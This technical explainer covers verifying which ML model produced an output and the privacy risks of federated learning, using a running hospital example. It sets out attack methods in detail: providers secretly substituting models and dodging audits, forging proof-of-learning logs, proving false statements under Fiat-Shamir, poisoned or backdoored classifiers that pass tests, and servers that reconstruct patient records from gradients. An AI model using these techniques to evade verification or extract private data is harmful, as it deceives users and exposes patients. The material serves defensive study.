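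A signed model can already be poisoned, because the hospitals sign it after training. If one of them mislabelled its scans, the other nine may sign the result without knowing. They can add a provenance record, a signed statement of which data, code and settings went into the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats model signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of this kind. If the hospitals later discover a bad batch of scans, they can use the record to find which versions to withdraw. But the signature is still valid if the signer lists one dataset and trains on another.

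### How often do providers switch models?

The best evidence of substitution concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass users on to official models such as GPT-5. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. An audit of three found widespread differences between their behaviour and that of the official services. At some of the addresses tested, the answers showed signs of coming from a different model than the one advertised. This doesn't show that the original developers substitute models too, but they have similar opportunities. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the ways a provider can save money: using a smaller model or less precise weights, skipping layers, shortening the input, or reusing a stored answer to an earlier question.

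Someone with a copy of the advertised model can test for substitution using only the text of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer is to that model. Harmless changes in settings make all the answers more or less surprising together, while a substitute model writes some answers that remain unusual. One audit uses 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider can recognise special test queries and send them to the real model, so the requests should look ordinary.

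The hospitals have the weights, so they can audit the cloud operator by rerunning some scans. Suppose the operator sends 5 percent of queries to a cheaper model. A random sample of 100 queries has a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one that went to the cheaper model. But if that model gives the right label in 19 of 20 cases, the sample has only about a 22 percent chance of containing a wrong label. The audit works much better if the operator must also record the exact scores, which differ between models on almost every scan.

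A clinic can't do this because it doesn't have the weights. It needs either attestation from a TEE or a proof it can check without the weights.

### Freivalds' check

Most of the work in a model is matrix multiplication, and Freivalds' check verifies a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose the operator has to multiply

*A* = (1 2; 3 4) and *B* = (5 6; 7 8),

where a semicolon starts a new row. It returns *C* = (19 22; 43 50). The checker picks a random vector, say *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it.

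1. *Br* = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23).
2. *A*(*Br*) = (1·17 + 2·23, 3·17 + 4·23) = (63, 143).
3. *Cr* = (19·1 + 22·2, 43·1 + 50·2) = (63, 143).

The results match. If the operator had returned 51 instead of 50, step 3 would have given (63, 145).

Errors in several entries can cancel out, as in a first row of (21, 21), which also gives 21 + 42 = 63. The operator can arrange this only if it knows *r*, so the checker must choose *r* after receiving *C*. If each entry of *r* is equally likely to be any of a million values, a false product passes with probability at most one in a million. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications and checking it takes about 50 million.

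*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to let a TEE verify the heavy arithmetic done by an ordinary GPU. The TEE can draw a fresh *r* each time, whereas Soter took its test inputs from a small fixed set that an attacker could learn. Older designs computed softmax inside the TEE, which is slow for long inputs. Chen and colleagues move it to the GPU and verify the result. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, the first token appeared 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than in the older design. The system doesn't try to keep the weights or inputs secret from the GPU.

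### From a sum to a proof

A clinic without the weights can hold a commitment to them, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. One common type, the Merkle tree, hashes each block of weights, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. The provider can later show a single block and the few hashes that connect it to the top hash. The hospitals would sign and publish the top hash so clinics know it belongs to the right model.

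The provider then has to prove that the committed weights produced the diagnosis. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum. In the example above, the bottom right entry of *C* is 3·6 + 4·8 = 50. The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single point.

1. Both sides turn the row (3, 4) into a line with *a*(0) = 3 and *a*(1) = 4, which is *a*(*x*) = 3 + *x*. The column (6, 8) becomes *b*(*x*) = 6 + 2*x*. The claim is now that *a*(0)*b*(0) + *a*(1)*b*(1) = 50.
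2. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends *p*(*x*) = 18 + 12*x* + 2*x*².
3. The clinic checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
4. It picks a random number, say 5, and checks that *p*(5) = 128 equals *a*(5)*b*(5) = 8·16.

A provider that claims 51 must send a different polynomial, such as 18 + 13*x* + 2*x*². This passes step 3, but step 4 gives 133 instead of 128. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and real systems choose the random number from a set so large that picking one of those points is practically impossible.

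The clinic needs only *a*(5) and *b*(5), not the full row and column. The value *a*(5) = −4·3 + 5·4 is a weighted sum of the row's entries, and the commitments used in these proofs have extra structure that lets the provider prove such a sum without revealing the row. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds because each round halves the number of terms. The proof works backwards through the layers, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input, until it reaches the scan, which the clinic has. For a nonlinear step such as ReLU, the provider proves that each input and output appear together in a public table.

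In practice, the provider computes each of the clinic's random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. This method, called the Fiat-Shamir transform, produces a file that anyone can check later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider also masks the numbers in it, because values such as *a*(5) reveal a little about the weights. Solberg (2026) calculates in *Sable* that about 19,000 proofs from his system, which lacks this masking, would reveal the whole model.

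### Rounding and exact comparison

Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they process together, so an honest provider can get slightly different scores when it processes the same scan twice. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one token and then every token after it.

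Proof systems avoid this by using an integer version of the model with exact rounding rules. The provider then has to serve that version. Researchers testing FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, compared 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point model with the integer model. None matched the integer model's preferred token at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest provider serving the floating-point model could therefore fail an exact check.

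The integer version can also be less accurate. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, had 8.3 percent higher perplexity than the original and chose the same next token at 86.3 percent of positions. The integer versions of two other models scored 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points lower than the originals on a test of general knowledge. The hospitals would have to validate the integer classifier separately, particularly on scans near the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased".

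Arithmetic in these proofs also wraps around at a prime, which in Sable is about 2.1 billion. If the prime were 101, for example, a dishonest provider could pass off 151 as 50. Designers therefore have to prove that honest values stay below the prime and that a provider cannot exploit the wrapping to pass off false ones.

### What a proof of inference costs

*TopLoc* (January 2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days, or roughly 1,000 seconds per token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once instead of starting again for every token. The table compares zkLLM, an influential system from 2024, with two published in November 2026.

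| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one pass | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17 seconds on 24 threads | Yes |
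| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds on one core | No |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and most of the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve's nine seconds is an average across batches of 24 requests, so at that speed a single customer would wait almost four minutes for a proof.

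Proofs for smaller models can be generated without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkGPT, a 2025 system, takes 21.8 seconds on a server processor to prove one pass of GPT-2, a small language model. DeepProve, a newer system, reaches 174 tokens per minute with the same model, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes it as early-stage. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Attestable hasn't published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

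Generating a proof still takes far longer than running the model. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own program for running the integer model, and cost 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That would be expensive for a chatbot but trivial compared with the price of a medical diagnosis. The hospitals' classifier also gives its answer in one pass and may be much smaller than these models.

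The proofs differ in how much of the answer they check. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. A stricter setting checks every token but accepts some that weren't the model's first choice. Solberg, who works for a competitor, notes that FlashProve still accepts a shortened answer, while Sable checks every token, any random choice of tokens, and where the answer stops.

Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The fast prover and verifier have no such proofs, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. The time the prover takes might also reveal something about the model's weights, a problem Anthropic left for later work.

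### Cheaper checks

In refereed delegation, two providers run the same model. If their results disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their records differ and recomputes only that step. The method requires at least one honest provider and software that gives identical results on both machines.

An activation fingerprint is a compressed record of the numbers a model computes as it runs. *TOPLOC*, the conference version of the paper cited above, describes a method that stores this record in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the model on the finished answer and compares the two records, allowing for rounding. This is faster than generating the answer because the checker can process all its tokens together. The method made no mistakes in the paper's tests, but the checker needs the weights and the customer's data. It would suit the hospitals when they audit the operator,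 if the clinics agree to share the scans.

Spot checks reduce the computation needed for proving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to every intermediate value and opens a few randomly chosen paths through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4 milliseconds. However, the 3.4 MB proof contains the weights along the chosen paths, so a clinic could collect weights over many queries.

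Song's FlashProve-Next hides the weights and accepts ordinary floating-point results, as long as each sampled step stays within its rounding error. By default, it is guaranteed to catch only a provider that falsifies at least half of the computation or half of the tokens. Each sample misses such fraud with a probability of at most one half, so 105 samples all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability must be that small because a dishonest provider can privately try an enormous number of false proofs until one passes. To catch a provider that falsifies a tenth, the system needs 691 samples, which take about 6.6 times as much work. Proving an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

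A TEE has much lower overhead than any full proof and works with unmodified floating-point models, but the clinic has to trust the chipmaker and whoever has physical access to the machine. A proof is worth the extra overhead when the clinic doesn't trust them, or when it may need to show a court years later which model made a diagnosis.

### Proving how a model was trained

Proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, relies on a training log. The trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the log if each run ends close to the next checkpoint. The inventors hoped that faking a log for a stolen model would take as much work as training one.

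Passing a proof-of-learning check, in which a verifier repeats training steps between saved checkpoints, doesn't prove that someone trained the model, because the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences. Suppose a weight started at 0 and ended at 1, and the verifier accepts an error of up to 0.01. A thief who has only the final weight can invent 200 steps of 0.005 each and claim a learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each change) close to zero. When the verifier repeats a step, the weight barely moves and ends up about 0.005 from the next checkpoint, so the step passes. A verifier can reject suspicious learning rates, but *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) described forgeries that took little computation and worked under many settings of the check. Later proposals such as *OVIG* (2026) look for evidence in the gradients, from which a trainer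 computes the updates.

If an auditor could repeat the training exactly, there would be no need to tolerate small differences in the results. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, from 2024, achieves this by computing with extra digits and then rounding. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two GPUs might round it differently, the trainer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave identical results on three types of GPU for models with 23 million and 117 million weights. But the auditor has to repeat the training and see the data, and the hospitals cannot allow that for patient records.

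A zero-knowledge proof of training keeps the data secret. The overhead figures below come from Xia and colleagues, except the one for zkDL, which comes from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

| System | What it proves | Model size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Each update in training | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update |
| VeriLoRA | Each update in fine-tuning, with only a small add-on changing | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per update |
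| VeriDP | That training included the steps differential privacy requires | Up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34–8.5 seconds per record on one processor core |
| zkLLMPoT | That the finished model reaches a stated error on inputs chosen by an auditor | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds per 512-token test |

At 200 seconds each, 10,000 updates would take 23 days to prove. For a model the size of zkDL's, they would take less than three hours, so proving the training of a small classifier is feasible. Proofs of training also reveal the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which computation to check. The method in the last row avoids most of the computation by testing the result of training instead of the process. Its times are less certain than the others, because *zkLLMPoT* (2026) adds up separate measurements of individual operations on artificial data.

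### A practical attack on Fiat-Shamir

The sum-check example shows why nobody should be able to predict the random number. A provider that knows the number will be 5 can send 13 + 13*x* + 2*x*². This gives 13 + 28 = 41 in step 3 and 128 in step 4, so the false sum of 41 passes both checks. The Fiat-Shamir transform is supposed to prevent this, because any change to the polynomial also changes its hash and therefore the random number.

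Security proofs for the transform treat the hash as a perfectly random function, but a real hash function is a short program, and a larger program can contain a copy of it. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) used this to attack a standard proof system that applies sum-check layer by layer. They wrote a program that calculates the random number its own proof will receive, then uses that number to prepare a false result that passes the check. They could also rewrite any program so that it gives the same output as the original on every input but has a valid proof for a false output of their choice.

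The danger is greatest when the person choosing the program might cheat, as on a blockchain that accepts programs from strangers. A clinic that checks proofs for one agreed model design faces less risk, since a normal classifier doesn't need to compute a hash. Recursive proofs need more care because they shorten a long proof by proving that a verifier would accept it, and the verifier computes the hash. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs this way.

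Experts disagree about how much this matters. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to real attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green is more worried about the method behind the security proofs. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), he warns that idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

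The clinics can protect themselves by accepting proofs only for a program that they or someone they trust has examined. Designers can choose a hash that is too complex for the proved program to compute, or require a computationally demanding puzzle for each random number so that a program can't easily predict the number. These measures block the known attack, but they don't restore a general proof of security.

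A simpler and more immediate risk is that programmers forget to include the claim in the hash. A cheat can then learn the random number first and choose a false claim to match it. Auditors have found this flaw in modern proof systems, so a buyer should ask for an independent code review that checks what goes into the hash.

### When every proof is valid

A classifier trained on mislabelled scans still misses the disease, even if the hospitals sign the model and supply a proof for every update and diagnosis. The proofs show only that the stated computation produced the weights from the committed data and the diagnosis from those weights.

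Proofs become more useful when someone has tested the model. If an independent laboratory evaluates the committed weights, each later proof shows a clinic that it received the model the laboratory tested. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) considered proofs of the model version feasible and commercially useful for this reason. The hospitals could also prove the classifier's accuracy on scans chosen by the laboratory. If the laboratory chose the scans after the hospitals had committed to the weights, the hospitals couldn't adapt the model to the test. The result applies only to scans like those in the test. A backdoored classifier would pass, and even inspecting the weights would miss some backdoors.

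## Federated learning and what the server can still learn

In federated learning, the patient records stay at the hospitals, but in every round of training each hospital sends numbers computed from its records to a server on the cloud operator's machines. Those numbers are sometimes enough to reconstruct a record exactly.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term federated learning and introduced its standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round works as follows.

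1. The server sends the current weights to all participants, or to a random selection if there are thousands of them.
2. Each hospital *k* trains the model on its own *n*ₖ records, in small batches, and ends up with new weights *v*ₖ.
3. It sends *v*ₖ, or the difference from the old weights, to the server.
4. The server averages the results, giving more influence to hospitals with more records. With *n* records in total, the new model is

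*w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *v*ₖ.

Suppose only two hospitals take part and one of the weights starts at 0.50. A hospital with 300 scans moves it to 0.62 and a hospital with 100 scans moves it to 0.46. The new value is (300·0.62 + 100·0.46)/400 = 0.58.

Averaging works because every client starts the round from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models, the result was better than either model if both had started from the same random weights, but bad if they had started from different ones.

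In federated averaging, a hospital that trains on its 3,000 scans twice, in batches of 30, updates its weights 200 times before it sends anything. In a simpler variant called FedSGD, each hospital computes and sends a single gradient, which is a list of how fast the error changes as each weight changes. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD.

By itself, federated learning protects against theft or misuse of a central archive of scans, because there isn't one. In *SoK*, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) therefore count it as a form of data minimisation, the legal principle of collecting only what a task requires. They also point out that it protects only training data, so the clinics' scans need a different defence.

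McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the records it was computed from and usually contains much less. But they also pointed out that if a text model has one input for each word in the dictionary, the gradient is nonzero only for the words the user typed, so the server can tell which words those were.

### Recovering a record by division

A neuron in the first layer of a model computes *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* is the patient's record. If *c* is the rate at which the error changes with *z*, then by the chain rule the gradient for the weights is *cx* and the gradient for the bias *b* is *c*. The server receives both gradients and divides the first by the second to get *x*.

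If the record is (6, 2, 9) and *c* is 0.5, the hospital sends (3, 1, 4.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The server can recover the record by dividing (3, 1, 4.5) by 0.5, without using the weights or the diagnosis.

When a batch contains several records, their gradients add up and the division gives a blend of the records. But a record contributes to the gradient of a ReLU neuron only if it activates that neuron. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division still returns that record exactly.

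*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gives a way to continue from there. Suppose a second record, (1, 8, 3), shares another neuron with the first, where *c* is 0.2 for the first record and 0.3 for the second.

1. The hospital sends (1.5, 2.8, 2.7) and 0.5 for this neuron. Division gives (3, 5.6, 5.4), which belongs to no patient.
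2. The server has already recovered (6, 2, 9) from the other neuron. It runs the model on that record and computes its share of the gradient, (1.2, 0.4, 1.8) and 0.2.
3. It subtracts this share, which leaves (0.3, 2.4, 0.9) and 0.3. Division now gives (1, 8, 3).

A server that only observed honest training recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also recovered all 64 records in a batch of tabular data. Each recovered record can expose others. The attack also recovers each record's label and can confirm that a recovered record is genuine without seeing the original.

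Two conditions must hold. The first layer must connect every input to every neuron and use ReLU, and the participants must send the gradient of a single batch, as in FedSGD. Most image classifiers begin with convolutions, but models for tabular data, such as laboratory values, often begin with a fully connected layer.

### Reconstruction by trial and error

For other models, the server can search for an image that would have produced the gradient it received. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the search as

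*x̂* = arg min ‖∇*L*(*w*, *x*′) − *g*‖²,

where *g* is the received gradient, *x*′ is a guess and ∇*L*(*w*, *x*′) is the gradient that the guess produces. The server starts with random noise, computes its gradient, and adjusts the pixels so that the two gradients become more alike. After thousands of such adjustments, the noise may turn into the patient's scan. Attackers usually add a preference for smooth images, because many meaningless patterns produce almost the same gradient.

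The first attack of this kind, Deep Leakage from Gradients (2019), worked on small, simple networks. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), this attack and its best-known successor work less well on batches of more than eight images, while a later attack, GradInversion, worked on batches of up to 48. Larger batches are harder to attack because the server has the same number of equations but more unknown pixels to solve for.

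Text is made of tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker can check whether each candidate token fits the gradient. In DAGER, an attack published in 2024, a server that only observed training used this to recover whole batches of up to 128 texts from the gradients of language models.

| Attack | Server | Main condition | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradInversion | Observes | Image classifier; preferences for realistic images | Images from batches of up to 48 |
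| SPEAR | Observes | Fully connected layer with ReLU | Whole batches of up to about 25 images |
| Cascade | Observes | The same, in the first layer | 94–100% of batches of up to 128 images |
| Trap weights | Alters the model | The same, with 1,000 neurons | About half of a batch of 100 |
| Cascade with altered biases | Alters the model | The same | 98% of a batch of 300 |

### Do the attacks work in practice?

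Many early demonstrations made the attacker's task easy. *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that most used small batches or assumed that no two images in a batch shared a label. *CENSOR* (2025) tested five attacks with a batch of one image, the best case for the attacker, and concluded that the danger is mostly in the first few passes through the data.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) improved the search method, gave the attacker the correct labels and tested the attack on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They concluded that reconstruction by an observing server "appears improbable" in current configurations, even from a single image. Only one of the three object detectors was vulnerable, and only if participants trained it in a mode meant for inference.

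Their improvement also shows that information can leak through more than the gradients. Many image models keep a running average of the values inside each layer, and participants send it along with their update. By default, the new average is 90% the old average and 10% the current batch's average. If the server sent out 10 and gets back 10.4, the batch's average was (10.4 − 0.9 × 10)/0.1 = 14. The server can then look for images that produce exactly this average.

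Most of these authors work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but they acknowledge leaving out servers that alter the model, attackers with a generative model trained on similar images, and any data other than images. They also left out attacks by division because these typically require an altered model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have since shown that they don't always require one.

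The two results are compatible because they concern different models. If the hospitals train a convolutional scan classifier and change the model hundreds of times before sending an update, a server that only observes will probably not be able to reconstruct a scan. If they train a model on blood values and send one gradient per batch, they should assume that the server can read the records.

### What many rounds give away

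A server that can't reconstruct records can still try membership inference on a record it already has, and it can repeat the test on the same hospital after every round.

In support of their one-round system, HE-OFT, Kanpak and colleagues cite an attack that pools a client's updates over many rounds. It correctly identifies 25.3 percent of the records in the training data, compared with 0.18 percent from a single snapshot, while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the records that weren't in it.

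The figures come from *FedMIA*, in which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, with ten participants over 300 rounds. One figure is for an attack that uses the model's error on the record, and the other is for a different attack that tracks this error from round to round. Kanpak and colleagues attribute the whole increase to repetition, but the experiment can't show that. The same table includes a closer comparison, between two attacks that measure how well an update's direction matches the record's gradient. The basic attack found 7.3 percent of members, and the one that averages the measure found 54.7 percent.

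Zhu and colleagues' attack found 67 percent. In each round, it measures how closely the target hospital's update matches the gradient of the patient's record, then does the same for the other nine hospitals. Those nine don't have the record, so any match with their updates is due to chance. If the target hospital's update matches more closely than theirs round after round, the patient was probably in its data.

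On photographs of skin diseases, the attack found 62 percent of members with AlexNet but only 32 percent with ResNet-18. On image generators, it never found more than 5 percent. It reached 98 percent or more when each participant's data came mostly from a few classes, as a specialist cancer hospital's would, but in that case the label alone gives a good guess.

More local training between updates made the attack stronger, but it also helps prevent exact reconstruction. The hospitals therefore can't solve both problems by choosing the right number of training passes, and they need to hide the individual updates from the server.

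### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates. In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose three hospitals have the updates 4, 7 and 2. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 5, hospitals 1 and 3 share 3, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 6.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message |
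|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + 5 + 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | − 5 + 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | − 3 − 6 | −7 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 13 |

In practice the numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as in secret sharing, so that each message is equally likely to be any number below the modulus. Federated averaging also needs the record counts, so each hospital masks *n*ₖ*v*ₖ and *n*ₖ separately, and the server divides the sum of the first by the sum of the second.

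A mask has to be as long as the update. To avoid sending that much data to each other, each pair of hospitals uses a key exchange to agree on a short secret seed, which both expand into the same millions of random-looking numbers.

#### When a hospital drops out

If hospital 3 loses its connection before it sends its message, the server gets 12 + 8 = 20. The two updates add up to 11. The other 9 comes from the masks 3 and 6, which hospital 3's message would have cancelled.

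The standard protocol, which Google researchers published in 2017, handles this by having each hospital split the key used to calculate its masks into shares before the round and give one to each of the others. For example, a hospital can share the number 5 by picking a random line that has the value 5 at zero, say 5 + 4*x*, and handing out its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 13 and 17. Any two shares are enough to work out the line and recover the 5, but a single share gives no information about it if the arithmetic wraps around. Using a curve of higher degree increases the number of shares needed. When hospital 3 disappears, enough of the others send their shares of its key to the server, which calculates the masks 3 and 6 and subtracts them.

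But if hospital 3 was only slow, its message of −7 may arrive after the server has learned its masks, and the server could then work out the 2. To prevent this, each hospital adds one more mask of its own and shares that as well. The others reveal the key to a hospital's pairwise masks if it dropped out, or its own mask if it stayed, but they must never reveal both for the same hospital.

A lying server can try to get both of hospital 3's secrets by telling some hospitals that hospital 3 has left and others that it is still there. With ten hospitals and a threshold of five, it could collect five shares of each secret. A threshold of six prevents this because the server would need twelve answers from ten hospitals. If two hospitals work with the server and answer both ways, the threshold has to be seven, and then the round fails if more than three hospitals drop out.

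#### What it costs

Zhu and colleagues say that secure aggregation would block their attack but that its overhead hinders practical use. This objection is weak for ten hospitals. They form only 45 pairs, so the keys and shares add up to a few kilobytes per hospital. An update for a classifier with 11 million weights takes about 44 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, and masking makes it hardly any longer.

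The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants, so the overhead matters more with thousands of phones. With 1,024 participants each sending about a million 16-bit numbers, the 2017 protocol needed 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the updates openly. Later versions pair each phone with only some of the others.

Homomorphic encryption can also hide updates, but it is slower. Kanpak and colleagues describe SHE-LoRA, in which each participant encrypts only 0.125 percent of the parameters of a 70-billion-weight model. This still takes 242 seconds and produces 386 megabytes per update, and the rest of the update is sent unencrypted. All participants hold the same key, so the server can decrypt everyone's contributions with the help of any one of them. POSEIDON, which splits the key and trains entirely under encryption, took 88 minutes to train a convolutional network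 with ten participants.

### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation imitates a trusted party that announces only the sum of the updates, but that sum can reveal a lot. If nine of ten hospitals collude, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the tenth's, as with the patient counts in the ring of sums. Kanpak and colleagues note that if the nine also see the total for each class, they can work out how many patients with each diagnosis the tenth has. HE-OFT therefore keeps these totals encrypted.

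The server can also attack the sum directly. If ten hospitals each send a gradient computed on 12 records, the sum is, apart from a constant factor, the gradient of one batch of 120. The cascading attack works on batches of that size, so masking shouldn't stop it. The server would get the records without learning which hospital each came from, but a record with enough detail would still identify the patient.

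Sums from several rounds can reveal individual updates if different hospitals take part each time. Suppose the updates are again 4, 7 and 2, and only two hospitals take part in each round.

1. Hospitals 1 and 2 give the sum 11, hospitals 1 and 3 give 6, and hospitals 2 and 3 give 9.
2. Every hospital has taken part twice, so the three updates add up to (11 + 6 + 9)/2 = 13.
3. Subtracting the 9 of hospitals 2 and 3 leaves 4 for hospital 1.

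Real updates change between rounds, so the server gets only an estimate of each hospital's average update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes how a server can compute this estimate by least squares, a standard method for fitting noisy equations, and use it for membership inference. The hospitals can prevent this by requiring all ten to take part in every round, but then one broken connection stops the training.

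### A server that alters the model

So far we have assumed that the server follows the protocol. A malicious server can also choose the weights it sends out, and the hospitals will compute their updates on whatever they receive.

The server could, for example, check whether a hospital has a certain patient's record by setting up one neuron that fires only for that record. The neuron's gradient is nonzero if the hospital has the record and zero otherwise. *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022) describes an attack that determines this with a single request to the hospital. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023), by Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, presents another attack, designed for use against participants who add noise to their own data.

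Altering the weights also helps the server reconstruct records. The cascading attack requires some neurons that respond to one record, some to two, and so on. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi arrange this mainly by changing the biases of the first layer. One version of the attack needs no sample data and recovered 98 percent of a batch of 300 records, as many as ten hospitals would contribute with batches of 30. Secure aggregation therefore offers little protection against a server that can make these changes.

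The server can also send different models to different hospitals. To isolate hospital 1's update, it sends that hospital the normal model and sends the others a model whose ReLU neurons never fire, which makes their gradients zero throughout the layers the server targets. In the example with three hospitals, the updates become 4, 0 and 0. The masks cancel as usual, so the sum is hospital 1's update. Researchers published this attack in 2022, and the masked messages show no sign of it.

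A server can get the same result more simply by registering fake participants. If nine of the ten are fake, the server knows their updates and masks and can subtract them.

### Countermeasures

#### Checking the model and the participants

Before training, the hospitals can detect inconsistent models by comparing signed hashes of the weights they received. They can also mix the hash into the seeds for their masks. If hospital 1 then gets a different model from the others, its masks don't cancel theirs, and the sum is random noise.

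This doesn't catch a server that sends the same altered model to everyone. Valadi and colleagues say participants can detect such manipulation by inspecting the model or the gradients. That may be true of crude changes, but changes to the biases alone are easier to overlook. A better option for ten hospitals is to send their masked and signed messages to each other as well as to the server, add them up and calculate the next model themselves. The server then can't choose the weights of any model after the agreed starting one. Sharing the messages is safe because they reveal nothing beyond the sum. For a model with 11 million weights, each hospital would download about 400 megabytes per round.

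With a minimum cohort size, participants refuse to reveal any shares unless enough others are taking part. The minimum should count only participants whose identity has been checked, since fake ones add no protection. Checking identities is difficult with phones but easy with ten hospitals, which can exchange public keys in person. If three of the hospitals might collude with the server, the minimum must be high enough that the sum still includes enough honest hospitals without those three.

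#### Two servers

The hospitals can also secret-share each update between two servers run by different companies. Each server adds the shares it receives, and only the two totals together give the sum of the updates. The hospitals don't have to exchange masks with each other, but the companies must not collude.

*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) extends this idea to hide the model from the participants too. It pairs up participants, who train a secret-shared model on secret-shared data, and two servers combine the results. It trained up to 13 times as fast as AriaNN, an earlier system in which the server had to work with every participant separately.

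FuSeFL assumes that participants follow the protocol. It also assumes that the two participants in a pair can't collude, because a trusted server hides their identities from each other. Ten hospitals that have signed a contract with each other could easily guess who their partners are. Each hospital also sends shares of its patient data to its partner, so its lawyers would have to decide whether a random-looking share counts as a patient record.

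#### Aggregation inside a TEE

The server can run the aggregation code in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Each hospital checks the attestation and encrypts its update so that only this code can read it. The code can send every hospital the same model, enforce the minimum cohort size and delete the updates after each round. Unlike secure aggregation, it can also inspect individual updates for signs of manipulation.

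However, the cloud operator owns the machine and could attack its memory as described earlier. If the hospitals also mask their updates, an operator who breaks the TEE sees only sums, but the code inside the TEE can't inspect individual updates either.

### What deployed systems use

According to Valadi and colleagues, most deployed federated systems assume that the server follows the protocol. Some open-source frameworks offer stronger protection as an option, such as secure aggregation in Flower and encrypted updates in NVIDIA FLARE. But a hospital that installs either framework and runs a basic example gets ordinary federated averaging, in which the server sees every update.

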